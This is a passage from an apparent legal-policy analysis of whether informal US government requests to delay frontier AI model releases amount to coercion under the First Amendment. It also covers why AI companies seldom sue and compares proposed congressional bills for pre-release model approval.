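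The encryption cases are more useful to the mathematicians whom the NSA reportedly asked to pause, because a paper about how to attack a cipher is ordinary written speech. If the agency turned its proposed rules into a requirement to get permission before publishing, researchers would have a much stronger First Amendment claim than a company that wants to sell access to a model. If their employer pauses voluntarily, they have no similar government requirement to challenge.

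### When a request becomes a threat

The Administrative Procedure Act generally lets companies challenge only final decisions with legal consequences, and officials can say that an informal request has none. A company that feels threatened by a request would therefore probably rely on the First Amendment.

Officials may try to persuade a company to do something, but they may not use threats to suppress speech. The Supreme Court unanimously reaffirmed this in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). The NRA, a gun-rights group, alleged that New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had offered to be lenient about an insurer's unrelated violations if the insurer stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court allowed the lawsuit to continue. A lower court later gave Vullo immunity from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

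Courts ask whether a reasonable person would see the official's conduct, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. They consider four factors, none of which is decisive. The table applies these factors to Lutnick's reported call to Altman on June 24.

| Factor | Evidence of a threat | Evidence of persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and tone | In one account, Lutnick warned OpenAI not to go ahead without approval from more agencies | In another, he only wanted to be sure that the relevant agencies had tested and approved the model |
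| Power over the company | Lutnick had used export controls against Anthropic 12 days earlier | The two White House offices that reportedly made the original request don't regulate OpenAI |
| Whether the company felt threatened | OpenAI accepted a process that Altman told staff was not its long-term preference | OpenAI had already expected a staged release, and Altman later called the process productive |
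| Mention of consequences | Fable 5 was offline, so Lutnick didn't need to mention any | No published account has Lutnick threatening export controls or any other penalty |

Lutnick's power over the company is the strongest evidence of a threat. The government couldn't easily defend itself by arguing that its authority over hosted models is doubtful, because in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), on which *Vullo* relies, the Supreme Court found a Rhode Island commission's notices to distributors coercive even though the commission had no power to ban books. In July, HSF Kramer, a law firm outside the dispute, asked in *License to model* (2026) how voluntary the review process really was after the controls on Anthropic. Kessler's remark to Congress that the bureau had "tools at our disposal" also suggests a threat, but it came after GPT-5.6 was on sale, so it can't explain what OpenAI thought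 in June.

The government's best answer is that OpenAI knew it could refuse. Three weeks before the call, Trump had signed an order disclaiming any licensing requirement, and law firms such as Alston & Bird had told clients that taking part was explicitly voluntary. OpenAI had also offered officials early access before anyone shut down Fable 5, so it isn't obvious that the company was giving in to a threat when it accepted the result of the review.

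If Lutnick did warn Altman not to proceed, a judge could reasonably find that the call was coercive. But OpenAI would also have to show that Lutnick was trying to suppress speech, which is harder, and on the public evidence it would probably lose. Vullo allegedly wanted to punish a group for its views on guns, whereas officials reportedly worried about GPT-5.6 because it was good at hacking. Nothing suggests that they objected to OpenAI's opinions or the model's political statements. Anthropic had a much better claim against the Pentagon, because it had criticised officials in public before they acted.

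### Why companies seldom sue

A lawsuit usually takes longer than the delay it is meant to end. Anthropic won a preliminary injunction against the Pentagon quickly, but even that took 17 days, while GPT-5.6 was available to everyone 13 days after its limited release. Anthropic then waited until late August for a final ruling from the same judge, and a model can lose much of its commercial lead in that time.

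AI companies also need officials' goodwill, because a company that sues over one model will want the same agencies to test its next one, approve its trusted partners and buy its services. Anthropic was not a party to Legion's lawsuit and said it was grateful to the administration, according to a Reuters report relayed in Traders Union's *Legion LegalTech challenges U.S. order that cut Anthropic model access*. Anthropic had sued the Pentagon only after negotiations failed and it expected to lose billions of dollars, whereas talks over Fable 5 began within days.

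Informal requests are also hard to prove. A judge can't rely on a news report of what unnamed sources heard about Lutnick's call to Altman. OpenAI could describe the call firsthand, but its customers couldn't. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court turned away social media users who blamed the government for platforms' removal of posts, because they hadn't shown that officials, rather than the platforms, had caused the particular harm. A hospital left out of the GPT-5.6 preview would face the same difficulty, especially since the White House says companies make all release decisions.

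Officials keep adding expectations. Hashim and colleagues reported that the Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Hiring an auditor will probably cost most developers less than going to court over whether they are legally required to.

### Proposals for a statutory process

Days before the letter, Amodei proposed that any power to block a release should depend on an outside assessment, with protections against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", according to Rozenshtein. Anthropic then made a similar call in June for a transparent legal process "grounded in technical facts". Rozenshtein thought the legal basis for the letter was plausible but wanted Congress to set standards and a defined process.

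OpenAI moved towards the same position in September. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company wanted required tests, independent assessments, incident reporting and mandatory evaluations before deployment. A week later, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups asked the Senate to ensure that the government, not AI companies, sets the standards. They also wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws.

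Congress did not act that month. Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that the Senate Commerce Committee was holding bipartisan talks and that OpenAI was the company most supportive of them. On September 29, the leading developers instead signed a voluntary agreement at the White House.

Voluntary agreements also carry a legal risk, because competitors that agree to slow down may be breaking antitrust law. A lawsuit filed in September accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of doing this (AP, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). If Congress set a rule instead, companies could follow it without having to make an agreement with each other.

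The developers appealed again on November 30. In early December, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Amodei had proposed independent audits, government evaluators inside AI companies, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. He suggested letting the government block training as well as releases. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman asked for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and for companies to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold.

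The three bills before Congress that would let the government block dangerous models would also set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stricter state laws in place.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Senator Schiff | Representative Trahan |
| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
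| Rule for releases | Models must meet government standards; the commerce secretary can block one that is unacceptably dangerous | An advanced model needs approval before release | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block a dangerous model |
| Support | Both parties | One Democratic sponsor | Democratic sponsor, in talks with a Republican |

David Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to control. He argued that large developers can afford the fixed costs of audits and tests, while companies that make many small custom models can't. Compliance costs of $5 million a year, for example, would have little effect on OpenAI but would force a company with ten employees to close.

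Congress could deal with much of this by exempting small developers or less capable models. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially ones that people can download and strip of their safeguards. Exempting more of these models would weaken the law's protection. Informal arrangements don't help small companies much either, since few of them have seen the government's testing framework.

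The objection that required approval would be slow is harder to answer. A regulator that must approve every advanced model will have a queue, which could be long given CAISI's small budget. Officials also tend to get more blame for approving something dangerous than for delaying something useful. An informal request can be ended faster, with a phone call. According to S&P Global, Kessler told the House committee that more regulation doesn't mean more national security.

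A law could limit the delay by putting the burden on the government. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide within a short fixed period, go to court promptly if they wanted to ban a film, and prove their case there. The *Bernstein* panel applied the same requirements to encryption licences. Congress could give officials 30 days to test a model and let them block its release for longer only if they convinced a judge, in a closed hearing where necessary. Developers would know the longest possible wait, and a judge would see the evidence that Anthropic said it never received in June.

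Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, most of its rules wouldn't apply until the middle of 2028. But the commerce secretary would almost immediately get the power to issue emergency halting orders.
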